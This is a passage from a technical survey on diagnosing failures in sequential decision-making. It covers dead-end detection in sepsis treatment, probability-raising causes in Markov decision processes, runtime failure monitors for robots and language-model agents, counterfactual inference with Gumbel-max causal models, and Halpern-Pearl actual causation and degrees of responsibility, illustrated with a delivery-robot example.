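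If every patient either dies or recovers, $Q_R^*$ equals $1 + Q_D^*$, so in theory $Q_R$ adds no information. But both are estimated from limited data, and Fatemi and colleagues use $Q_R$ to confirm the results from $Q_D$. They prove that a threshold separates treatments certain to lead to death or a dead end from all others. The proof doesn't give its value, so they chose thresholds from the data. A red flag requires $Q_D$ to be at or below −0.25 and $Q_R$ at or below 0.75, and a yellow flag uses −0.15 and 0.85. A red flag can therefore mean an estimated risk of death of only 25%.

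The method flags a state using the median value over all treatments. The median protects against wild estimates for treatments that doctors rarely gave, but a state is a true dead end only if even the best treatment fails. On the narrow bridge, nine moves in ten are fatal, so the median move is certain to fail and the method would report a dead end. But the bridge has a safe move with a 0.90 chance of delivery, and there is no state where choosing correctly matters more.

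The study used records of 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each record summarized 44 measurements every four hours, and the treatments were 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The results below come from 282 test patients who died and 2,660 who survived, whose records were not used for training.

| Red flags | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
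| Patient apparently in a dead end, up to 48 hours before the end of the record | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Treatment judged harmful, 24 hours before the end | more than 12% | 0.6% |
| Flag lasting more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms when most patients survive. If the rates in the first row apply to the whole test group, they give about eight correct warnings and five false ones. Long-lasting flags are much more reliable, marking about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived.

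Fatemi and colleagues also examined 151 patients with enough data on either side of their first flag, red or yellow. The estimated values began to drop four to eight hours before that flag. Of these patients, 77 survived, so a first flag is better understood as a precursor to a dead end than as a dead end itself. Survivors and non-survivors had similar values and organ failure scores before the flag and diverged after it. The treatments patients received had lower estimated values than the safest fifth of the options, which the researchers take as a sign that better care was available.

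The records cannot confirm this. Doctors may have chosen drastic treatments because they saw signs of decline that were not in the data, which would make the treatments look more harmful than they were. The study also counts the end of a non-survivor's record as death, even if doctors had disconnected life support or the patient had asked to stop treatment. Some flags may therefore have predicted a decision to end care.

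### Looking at the worst outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) extends the method to give earlier warnings. The extended method estimates the full distribution of returns for each treatment and uses the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes (the worst tenth when $\alpha = 0.1$). An added training penalty keeps it from overrating treatments that are rare in the data.

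They tested both methods on 6,188 sepsis patients with hourly records. The new version gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average. It also more accurately separated patients who died from those who survived, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 against 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This measure covers all alarm thresholds, so greater sensitivity alone does not explain the improvement. But the warnings also came earlier for survivors, by about as much as for patients who died.

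The average of the worst outcomes adds less than it seems to. The true return is always −1 or 0, so its whole distribution depends on a single number, the probability of death $p$. The risk measure is then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min(1,\ p/\alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, every risk of 10% or more gives a value of −1. The states at steps 3 and 5 of the robot's run would both get −1, although the robot still had an even chance of avoiding failure at step 3 and none at step 5. If the estimates were perfect, using this measure would have the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold.

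Better training probably explains much of the gain. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised its score from 0.66 to 0.77, and learning distributions without the penalty had almost the same effect. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

### Causes that raise the probability of failure

Most precursors leave some hope of success. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, provide a formal definition that covers these milder cases as well. It combines two old principles from philosophy, that a cause makes its effect more likely and that it happens first. Let $E$ be the failure and $C$ a set of earlier states. $C$ is a strict probability-raising cause if, for every state $c$ in $C$ and every policy $\pi$ that can reach $c$ before the rest of $C$,

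$$\Pr{}_\pi(E \mid c \text{ is the first state of } C \text{ reached}) > \Pr{}_\pi(E)$$

A global probability-raising cause has to pass the test only as a whole:

$$\Pr{}_\pi(E \mid C \text{ reached}) > \Pr{}_\pi(E)$$

Under a fixed policy, a single state is a cause if failure is more likely from there than from the start, which means that its value is below the starting value. Based on their values, the states at steps 3, 4 and 5 of the five-step run would pass this test. The state at step 2 would not, even though the robot made its worst mistake there. The definition also excludes states that a run can reach only through another state in the set. If the state at step 3 always comes before the other two, it alone remains, as the earliest signal of the failure.

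One of the paper's examples is a system that fails half the time. A third of its runs enter state $c_1$, where failure is certain, and another third enter $c_2$, where the probability of failure is 1/4. Reaching $c_2$ lowers the chance of failure, so $c_2$ is not a cause on its own. But the two states together form a global cause, because runs that enter either one fail with probability 5/8, which is higher than the overall rate of 1/2.

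Baier and colleagues compare such sets using measures from statistics. Precision is the probability that failure follows once a run reaches the set. Recall is the probability that a failed run passed through the set beforehand. The f-score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Set | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ alone | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| $c_1$ and $c_2$ | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

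Adding $c_2$ catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Strict causes suit the task of finding states to avoid, while global causes suit a monitor that cannot tell certain states apart. Strict causes are also easier to compute. An algorithm can check one, or find the one with the best recall, in time polynomial in the size of the model. *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) extends the definitions to failures defined by a pattern of behavior over time instead of a single final state.

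Requiring the inequality to hold for every policy can exclude obvious causes. The robot's cliff path leads to failure with probability 0.90. But under a policy that always goes Right, failure has that same probability from the start, so entering the path doesn't raise it, and the path doesn't satisfy the inequality. Policies with memory can also violate the inequality. In another of the paper's examples, a state satisfies it under every policy that ignores the past, but not under one that acts differently on its second visit to the same place.

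*Formal Quality Measures for Predictors in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Klüppelholz and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement by measuring the share of memoryless policies for which a set is a probability-raising cause. The cliff path would score 100%, because policies that always go Right make up a negligible fraction of the total. The paper also averages precision, recall and the f-score over all memoryless policies. In a small communication network with uncertain loss rates, the average f-score for predicting a lost message was 0.43 for one node and 0.60 for another, so an engineer who could watch only one would learn more from the second.

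### When a warning comes too late

The state at step 5 of the robot's run predicts failure with perfect precision, but by then the robot can do nothing to prevent it. Precision and recall measure whether an alarm is correct, not whether anyone can still act on it. The small safety margins just before a loss in Beamrider may also appear too late for the agent to avoid the loss.

Some monitors, such as Sentinel in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), detect erratic movements and lack of progress as they occur rather than warning in advance. Others estimate risk from what the robot currently sees. They would miss the coming mistake at step 2, because the chance of success was still 0.95. To catch it, a monitor must evaluate the proposed action, which had a value of 0.60. The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining a detector that judges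 the current image with a model that predicts the consequences of the robot's next action before the robot carries it out.

Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts a failure only if the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain, and it still caught 91% of failures. Requiring only one of these signs gives faster warnings but more false ones. The paper recommends this option where a failure could injure people or damage expensive equipment.

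Even an accurate, timely warning can do harm if the response to it is poor. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict when language-model agents would fail. On new tasks, its area under the ROC curve was 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On questions that required combining several documents, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the version. None of the three agents tested improved on these questions.

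The effect depends on how many failing runs the intervention rescues and how many successful ones it ruins. If $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of failing runs rescued and $d$ the share of successful runs ruined, the change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ is the fraction of failures it rescues, and $d$ is the fraction of successes it ruins. The delivery robot fails in one run out of ten, so an intervention that rescued half of its failures would have to ruin fewer than 5.6% of its successes. In a simulated household where one agent failed 89% of the time, Vasudev and colleagues estimated $r$ at 12% and $d$ at 56% from 50 trial tasks. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, so intervention should help slightly. In the full test of 202 tasks,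 warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the accuracy of the prediction. Accuracy still affects $d$, since a perfect predictor would leave successful runs alone. They calculate that perfect prediction would have raised success on the document questions by 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded anyway. The experiments tested only simple interventions, in which the same agent had to work out how to recover.

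A weak warning can be more useful when a stronger policy is available to take over. In *AEGIS* (2026), a probe reads the internal activity of a robot policy and hands control to a more capable policy at the steps it flags. Early in a run, the probe's area under the curve was only 0.764, yet the system recovered twice as many failures as one that called on the stronger policy equally often without using the probe to choose when. In the five-step run, a helper that plays perfectly could have a 0.30 chance of delivery from step 4, whereas the original policy chose an action with a value of 0.05.

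Restarting is another option, and its value depends on what a new attempt could achieve in the time left. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this for an agent that fixes bugs in real software. They restored intermediate points in 47 failed runs and let the agent continue many times from each to estimate its probability of success from that point. They defined the point of no return as the first step from which this probability stayed below 15% with high statistical confidence. This point is specific to the agent and its remaining budget of steps, and another agent might still succeed from there.

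The largest drop in the chance of success typically came just over a quarter of the way through a run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 30 of the 47 runs, however, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single drop accounted for half the loss. For these runs, the best time to intervene may not coincide with any one mistake.

Shen and colleagues therefore looked for the first point at which starting over was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, compared with 53% for restarting at the point of no return. This assumes that the controller never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the success rate by 7 points. In 240 real restarts at the chosen points, the agent succeeded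 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

An agent may also notice a problem without fixing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In a third of them, some part of the system detected the fault, but the system's response never removed it.

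## Asking what would have happened in the same episode

Restarting a run changes the robot's luck as well as its choice. If the delivery robot goes back to the road and takes lane A in 1,000 rollouts, it will deliver about 920 parcels, which shows how good lane A is in general. Someone investigating the failed run wants to know whether the robot would have delivered the parcel by taking lane A on the day it failed in lane B. The failure is evidence about the conditions that day. If a fallen tree stopped the robot, it may well have blocked both lanes, but most of the 920 successful rollouts simulated days without a fallen tree.

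This narrower question is a counterfactual, and answering it requires a model in which an analyst can hold the run's chance events fixed.

### Writing the noise into the model

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise. For a decision process, the main equations are

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t) \qquad A_t = \pi(S_t, V_t)$$

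The noise $U_t$ contains all the chance in the environment at step $t$, and $V_t$ contains any randomness in the agent's choice. The functions themselves involve no chance, so a full set of noise values produces exactly one trajectory. That set of values is the context of the run. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show that any decision process can take this form, even one in which the agent sees only part of the state. They answer a counterfactual question in three steps:

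1. Infer the noise. Work out which noise values could have produced the recorded run, and how probable each one is.
2. Change the action. Replace the equation for that action with the alternative and leave the other equations alone.
3. Recompute. Run the equations forward with the inferred noise.

The agent's later actions still come from its policy, so they may differ from those in the record if the changed action leads to a different state.

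Suppose a single random number $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decides the result in both lanes, as with common random numbers. The robot delivers in lane B if $U$ is below 0.90 and in lane A if $U$ is below 0.92. It failed in lane B, so $U$ was at least 0.90. It would have delivered in lane A only if $U$ was between 0.90 and 0.92, which is a fifth of the remaining range. The probability that lane A would have led to delivery in this run is therefore 0.20, compared with 0.92 in new rollouts.

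The but-for test compares outcomes within a single context. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply it to sets of actions as well as single actions, and count a set as a but-for cause only if no smaller subset passes the test. Taking lane B was a but-for cause of the failure if $U$ was 0.91, but not if $U$ was 0.95, because lane A would then have failed too.

The analyst can't tell from the record which of these values $U$ had, and so can only give a probability that the choice was a but-for cause. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) sample many possible contexts, analyze each one and average the results. They found that if the record contains too little information about the context, the estimate of who was responsible may be poor even with unlimited computing power.

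### Same action values, different answers

The single number $U$ was an assumption. The lanes could instead have separate hazards, so that a pothole in one gives no information about the other. Or a road crew might close lane B on 10% of days and lane A on another 8%, but never both at once. The table compares the three cases.

| What links the lanes | Both lanes fail | Lane A delivers, if B failed | Lane A delivers, if B delivered | Lane A delivers overall |
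|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number decides both | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Separate hazards | 0.008 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Road crew closes one lane at most | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

All three models have the same transition probabilities and therefore the same action values, advantages and criticality scores. An analyst cannot tell them apart with any number of rollouts. Buesing and colleagues prove that counterfactual predictions, averaged over all the runs that might have occurred, always equal the ordinary prediction for the changed action, which explains the last column.

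The transition probabilities do limit the possible answers. Let $q$ be the probability that both lanes would fail on the same day. Lane B fails with probability 0.10, so

$$P(\text{A would deliver} \mid \text{B failed}) = \frac{0.10 - q}{0.10}$$

The joint probability $q$ cannot exceed 0.08, because lane A fails no more often than that, and it can be as low as 0. The answer therefore lies between 0.20 and 1.00. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity (PN): the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an action, given that both did occur. If the outcome has probability $p$ under the action taken and $p'$ under the alternative, then

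$$\frac{\max(0,\ p - p')}{p} \ \le\ \mathrm{PN}\ \le\ \frac{\min(p,\ 1-p')}{p}$$

Narrowing these bounds requires further assumptions or data. When the action raises the risk, the lower bound equals $1 - p'/p$, so it exceeds one half when the action more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for legal responsibility. Lane B multiplies the risk of failure by only 1.25 and would fall well short of that standard, although in the road-crew model the choice of lane certainly caused the failure.

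The lower bound is the exact answer if the effect is monotonic, meaning that lane A never fails on a day when lane B would have delivered. A pothole only in lane A would break this assumption. The formula also requires that hidden conditions affecting the outcome did not influence the choice of action. The robot meets this requirement because it always takes lane B, but doctors violate it when they react to unrecorded symptoms.

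At the junction, the failure rates are 0.10 after going Left and 0.90 after going Right, so the bounds only place the probability that going Right would have saved the parcel between 0 and 1. Under monotonicity this probability is 0, since the robot would never deliver by the cliff path on a day when it would fail by the road.

This result also depends on when the noise enters the model. The equations use one noise variable per step, shared by all states and actions. The bounds of 0 and 1 apply if what happens to the parcel on the cliff path depends on the same noise as the result in lane B. If it depends instead on the noise at the previous step, when the robot turns Right, and the noise is independent across steps, the answer is exactly 0.10. The recorded run then gives no information about that noise, because going Left always leads to the road. Moving an event to a different step can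 therefore change what the model implies about a past run, even though every action value stays the same.

A simulator with a fixed random seed gives a definite answer, but that answer may only reflect how somebody wrote the code. If the program draws one random number for the whole road, taking lane A would lead to a delivery in a fifth of the replayed failures. If it draws one for each lane, the figure would be 92%. When the goal is an average, sharing random numbers between rollouts only reduces the sampling error, but here the way they are shared determines the result.

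Counterfactuals are more trustworthy when the model represents the real sources of chance. Buesing and colleagues tested their method on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Every move has a fixed effect, but the agent sees only a small, random part of the board at a time. An analyst who knows the rules therefore only needs to infer the board's layout to work out what another move would have done.

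Recording more about each run can also narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose the robot's log includes the weather, storms occur on 8% of days and always block both lanes, and lane A never fails in fine weather. Then a failure in a storm would have happened in either lane, and a failure in lane B on a fine day was certainly due to the choice of lane. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the causal structure to rule out some possible models.

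### The Gumbel-max model

Most decision processes have more than two possible next states, usually with no natural order from better to worse, so monotonicity in the simple sense no longer applies. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate the difficulty with four states. The action taken leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the alternative with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. One way to draw the next state is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and choose the state whose segment contains a random number. If the run reached state 2, the same random number would have led the alternative to state 3 with the segments in numerical order, but to state 4 with the last two segments swapped.

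The first answer seems odd. The alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged, yet the outcome switches from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag rule out such cases with a condition called counterfactual stability. If the run reached state $i$, another action could have led to state $j$ instead only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities under the action taken and the alternative. In other words, the outcome changes only if the other state's probability has gone up relative to that of the state the run actually reached.

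They then propose a model that always meets this condition. The Gumbel-max model gives each possible next state its own noise value $g_k$ and picks the state with the highest total:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_k \big(\log P(k \mid S_t, A_t) + g_k\big)$$

Each $g_k$ is $-\log(-\log u_k)$, where $u_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This gives $g_k$ a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each state is selected with exactly its transition probability. To infer the noise, an analyst can draw many sets of values and keep those that reproduce the recorded transition, or use a faster method that samples suitable values directly. Applying the same values to the probabilities for another action gives the counterfactual.

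With only two outcomes, the result depends only on the noise for failure minus the noise for delivery. The robot fails in lane B if this difference exceeds $\ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$, and in lane A if it exceeds $\ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44$. The robot therefore fails in lane A only when it would also have failed in lane B. This is the monotonic case, so the answer is again 0.20. Oberst and Sontag prove that any model with two actions and two outcomes is monotonic if it satisfies counterfactual stability.

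The case for this model rests on intuition and convenience, since no data could distinguish it from others with the same transition probabilities. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge this. They suggest only that the model may be realistic in some settings, and recommend studying how much the results depend on it. For the robot, the intuition is right if most hazards affect the whole road, but wrong if the road crew is responsible, which is no less plausible than a fallen tree.

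Their test shows how a counterfactual can be useful even when it is wrong. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under a nearly optimal treatment policy, then trained a second policy on the records with glucose levels and diabetes status removed. The second policy was worse, but both the standard estimates from the records and the counterfactual estimate rated it as better. The counterfactuals also identified the roughly 10% of all patients who had died but would supposedly have survived under the second policy. For one of them, the full record showed that this policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model did not include glucose, so it had wrongly predicted a quick discharge.

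### Doubts about the choice of model

The answer from the Gumbel-max model can change with the way an analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose lane B leads to the customer's front door and lane A to the back door, and the analyst treats the two doors as different states. The chances of delivery are still 0.90 and 0.92. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive a formula for the probability that both actions lead to the same state $i$:

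$$P(\text{both lead to } i) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \max\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i},\ \frac{p'_j}{p'_i}\right)}$$

With a single state for delivery, the probability that both lanes fail is $1/(1 + 11.5) = 0.08$, and the probability that lane A would have delivered is 0.20, as before. With separate doors, the probability that both lanes fail is $1/(1 + 9 + 11.5) = 0.047$, and the probability that lane A would have delivered rises to 0.53, even though the hazards on the road are the same.

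The same formula shows that the Gumbel-max model does not keep outcomes the same as often as it could. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that its rate of matching outcomes is within a factor of two of the maximum, and that no single model can reach the maximum for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. They prefer to train a model to meet a measurable goal, such as low variance in the estimated difference between two treatments, and object to choosing one because it has one appealing property. Their trained models achieved lower variance than Gumbel-max.

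Low variance helps estimate an average effect from few samples, but it is a poor guide to what happened in one run. For the robot, the variance is lowest when the two lanes fail together as often as possible, so minimizing it would always give the answer 0.20, even on a road where the crew never closes both lanes.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which they find the Gumbel-max result implausible. A process moves from state 0 to state 1, although it could have moved to state 2. From a different starting state, the probability of reaching state 2 is normally 0.60, but the Gumbel-max model raises it to 0.65 after the observed transition. Lally and colleagues argue that seeing the process fail to reach a state it could have reached should not make that state more likely.

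### Finding the few changes that would have helped

Once an analyst has chosen a causal model, a search can find the actions most worth changing in a past run. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the Gumbel-max model to find the best alternative with at most $k$ changed actions. First they calculate counterfactual transition probabilities $P_\tau$ for each step of the recorded run $\tau$. They then work backward from the end. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps from state $s$, with at most $c$ changes left, and let $a$ be the recorded action at that step:

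$$h(s,r,c) = \max\begin{cases} R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s',r-1,c) \\[4pt] \max_{a' \ne a}\big[R(s,a') + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a')\, h(s',r-1,c-1)\big] \end{cases}$$

The top line keeps the recorded action, and the bottom line uses up one of the changes. The resulting policy for the past episode can recommend different changes depending on how the alternative run unfolds. In simulated tasks, the relative improvement was larger in more random environments, but the number of different recommended sequences grew quickly with $k$. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore suggest allowing only a few changes when the results are for a human reader.

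Tsirtsis and colleagues also applied the method to records of 73 people who had received cognitive behavioral therapy for depression, with 10 to 20 weekly sessions each. The state was one of five severity levels, and the action was one of 11 session themes. Changing up to three themes would have improved the expected outcome modestly for most patients, and by more than 3% for only a fifth of all patients. They take this to mean that most therapists' choices were close to optimal in retrospect.

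For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. Most of the recommended changes were in three sessions, the first of which came when the patient's symptoms had started to worsen after an earlier recovery. The method consistently replaced work on the patient's thought patterns with behavioral activation, which encourages people to become more active. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because work on thought patterns is very difficult while symptoms are severe.

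This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of one selected patient. The search can always choose to change nothing, so its expected outcome can't be worse than the recorded one, and a predicted improvement is weak evidence that the method works. The researchers also had little data, with at most 1,460 sessions from 73 patients to estimate the effects of 55 combinations of severity and theme. They acknowledge that the value of the explanations depends crucially on the choice of causal model.

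A recommended change doesn't necessarily mean the original decision was a mistake, either. The search uses what the run revealed about chance events, which the decision-maker could not have known. Suppose the robot had taken lane A and failed. If the lanes have separate hazards, the robot would have delivered with probability 0.90 by taking lane B in that run, so the search would recommend lane B even though it was the worse choice beforehand. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that actions chosen by an optimal policy may be suboptimal in retrospect.

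### Answers that hold in every model

Lally and colleagues calculate the range of counterfactual probabilities over all causal models that fit the transition probabilities, rather than choosing one model. Earlier methods had to solve an optimization problem that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lally and colleagues use formulas instead, which made their method 4 to 251 times as fast as Gumbel-max sampling in their tests.

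Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. The method therefore adds two conditions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely under another action, and an outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot become more likely. For the robot's failed run, the formulas give a range of 0.20 to 0.92. Monotonicity excludes the road crew case because delivery was possible in lane B but did not occur, so its probability in lane A cannot rise above the usual 0.92. An analyst who knew about the road crew could drop monotonicity. The range does not shrink to 0.20, because the method applies stability only to the transition that occurred, not to the days when lane B would have delivered.

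These ranges were narrower, and so more informative, in a fairly predictable gridworld (average width 0.08) than in a more random version (0.55). Lally and colleagues then looked for a robust policy, the one with the best guaranteed result across the whole range. In all five tests, its worst-case value was higher than that of a policy based on the Gumbel-max model. This is expected, because the method maximizes that value, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the assumed model. In a sepsis simulator, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for the robust policy and −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. However, the robust policy tends to repeat the recorded actions when an improvement isn't guaranteed, which can lower its average result. In one sepsis run that had ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

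These calculations assume that the analyst knows the exact transition probabilities. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) estimate an interval for each probability from recorded runs and allow for every value within it. In one gridworld, they calculated bounds on the value of an optimal policy, which was actually 333, and averaged the bounds over 100 recorded runs.

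| Basis for the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data narrowed the bounds, but a wide gap remained even with exact probabilities, because the causal model was unknown. More runs of the same kind cannot close that gap.

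The 2026 paper also gives a robust version of the search for a few changed actions, which finds the smallest number of changes that would guarantee a chosen expected return in every model consistent with the data. The Gumbel-max model often gave a smaller number, so its recommended changes might not have been enough. For the robot, no change guarantees even a 50% chance of delivery, because the guaranteed chance in lane A is only 20%.

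The number of changes needed also depends on what counts as a better outcome. In one gridworld run that ended in a fire, a policy allowed one change turned back toward the start at the second step. This avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent never reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the policy left the second step alone and changed the action that had led into the fire, and the agent reached the goal in over 60% of cases. The action an investigator would focus on therefore depends on whether they want to explain the fire or the failure to reach the goal.

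Lally and colleagues describe these minimal sets of changes as a counterpart to actual causes for cases where neither the causal model nor the context is known. Formal definitions of an actual cause take both as given. They also cover cases where a second cause would have produced the same outcome anyway, which the but-for test cannot handle.

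## Formal definitions of actual cause and degree of responsibility

The but-for test misses causes when something else would have brought about the same outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so by this test no vote caused it. In another example, which they take from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if she had not thrown. Philosophers call this preemption, and Suzy's throw fails the but-for test too.

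Applying the but-for test to sets of events helps in the election example, because any six of the votes together pass. It doesn't help in the bottle example, because the two throws together also pass, which makes Billy's throw part of the cause even though his rock hit nothing.

The same problem can arise with the delivery robot. Suppose a pothole stopped it in lane B, but a fallen tree would have stopped it in lane A. The failure does not depend on the choice of lane, even though that choice led the robot to the pothole.

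### Halpern's modified definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. All three versions take a structural causal model $M$ and a context $u$ as given. In the 2015 version, a set of variables $X$ having the values $x$ is an actual cause of an event $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

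1. **Factuality.** In the actual run, $X$ had the values $x$ and $\varphi$ occurred.
2. **Dependence under a contingency.** There are other variables $W$, with actual values $w^*$, and alternative values $x'$ for $X$, such that $\varphi$ does not occur if $X$ changes to $x'$ while $W$ stays at $w^*$:

$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w^*]\ \neg\varphi$$

3. **Minimality.** No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

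The contingency and the alternative values together form a witness. If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test.

In the bottle example, the model needs variables for who throws and for whose rock hits. Suzy's throw is an actual cause because, with Billy's rock held to its actual outcome of not hitting the bottle, the bottle survives if she doesn't throw. Billy's throw is not a cause because Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle if he doesn't throw, no matter which other variables are held at their actual values.

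The robot's choice of lane B is an actual cause for the same reason. The robot did not hit the tree, and if we hold that fixed and change its choice to lane A, it delivers the parcel. But this result depends on the model having a variable for hitting the tree. If the model contains only the lane and the outcome, there is no other variable to hold fixed, so lane B is not a cause. Chockler and Halpern similarly warn that a model with only the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

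The 2001 version lets the variables in $W$ take any values $w'$, including ones they did not have. To keep this freedom in check, it adds a requirement that $X = x$ be enough to produce the outcome under the contingency:

$$(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x,\ W \leftarrow w',\ Z' \leftarrow z^*]\ \varphi$$

This must hold for every subset $Z'$ of the variables outside $W$, set to their actual values $z^*$. The requirement rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw. But his rock actually missed, and if we hold that miss fixed, his throw does not break the bottle without Suzy's throw.

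Halpern (2008) recounts in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that Hopkins and Pearl found counterexamples in which the 2001 version still allowed too many contingencies. The 2005 version therefore requires $X = x$ to be enough for $\varphi$ even when only some of the variables in $W$ take their new values. The 2015 version doesn't need this requirement because, when $X$ and $W$ both have their actual values, the model reproduces the actual run, in which $\varphi$ occurred.

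In the election, each of the 11 votes is a cause under the 2001 version, because the result would have depended on it if five other voters had switched sides. Under the 2015 version, the other votes must stay as they were, so only a group of six votes is a cause, and each vote is part of one. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause in both earlier ones, so the 2015 version is the strictest of the three. He also writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

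### Degree of responsibility

All 11 voters helped to elect the candidate, but each of them mattered less than a voter in a 6–5 election would have. Chockler and Halpern capture this difference with a degree of responsibility:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result were 1,001–0, each voter's responsibility would be 1/501, and if it were 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have a responsibility of 1. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

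Under the 2015 definition, the degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the smallest possible number of variables in the cause and its contingency combined. The results for these examples stay the same, at 1/6 for six votes with no contingency and 1/2 for Suzy's throw with one variable held in place.

These degrees do not have to add up to 1, and in the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead uses the Shapley value to divide a fixed total among the agents.

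Computing a degree of responsibility requires knowing the context. For an agent who does not know it, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

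In the simple model with only the lane and the outcome, the robot's blame for taking lane B is the probability that lane B fails on a day when lane A would have been clear. The blame is 0.02 if one random number decides the result in both lanes, 0.092 if the lanes have separate hazards, and 0.10 if a road crew never closes both lanes.

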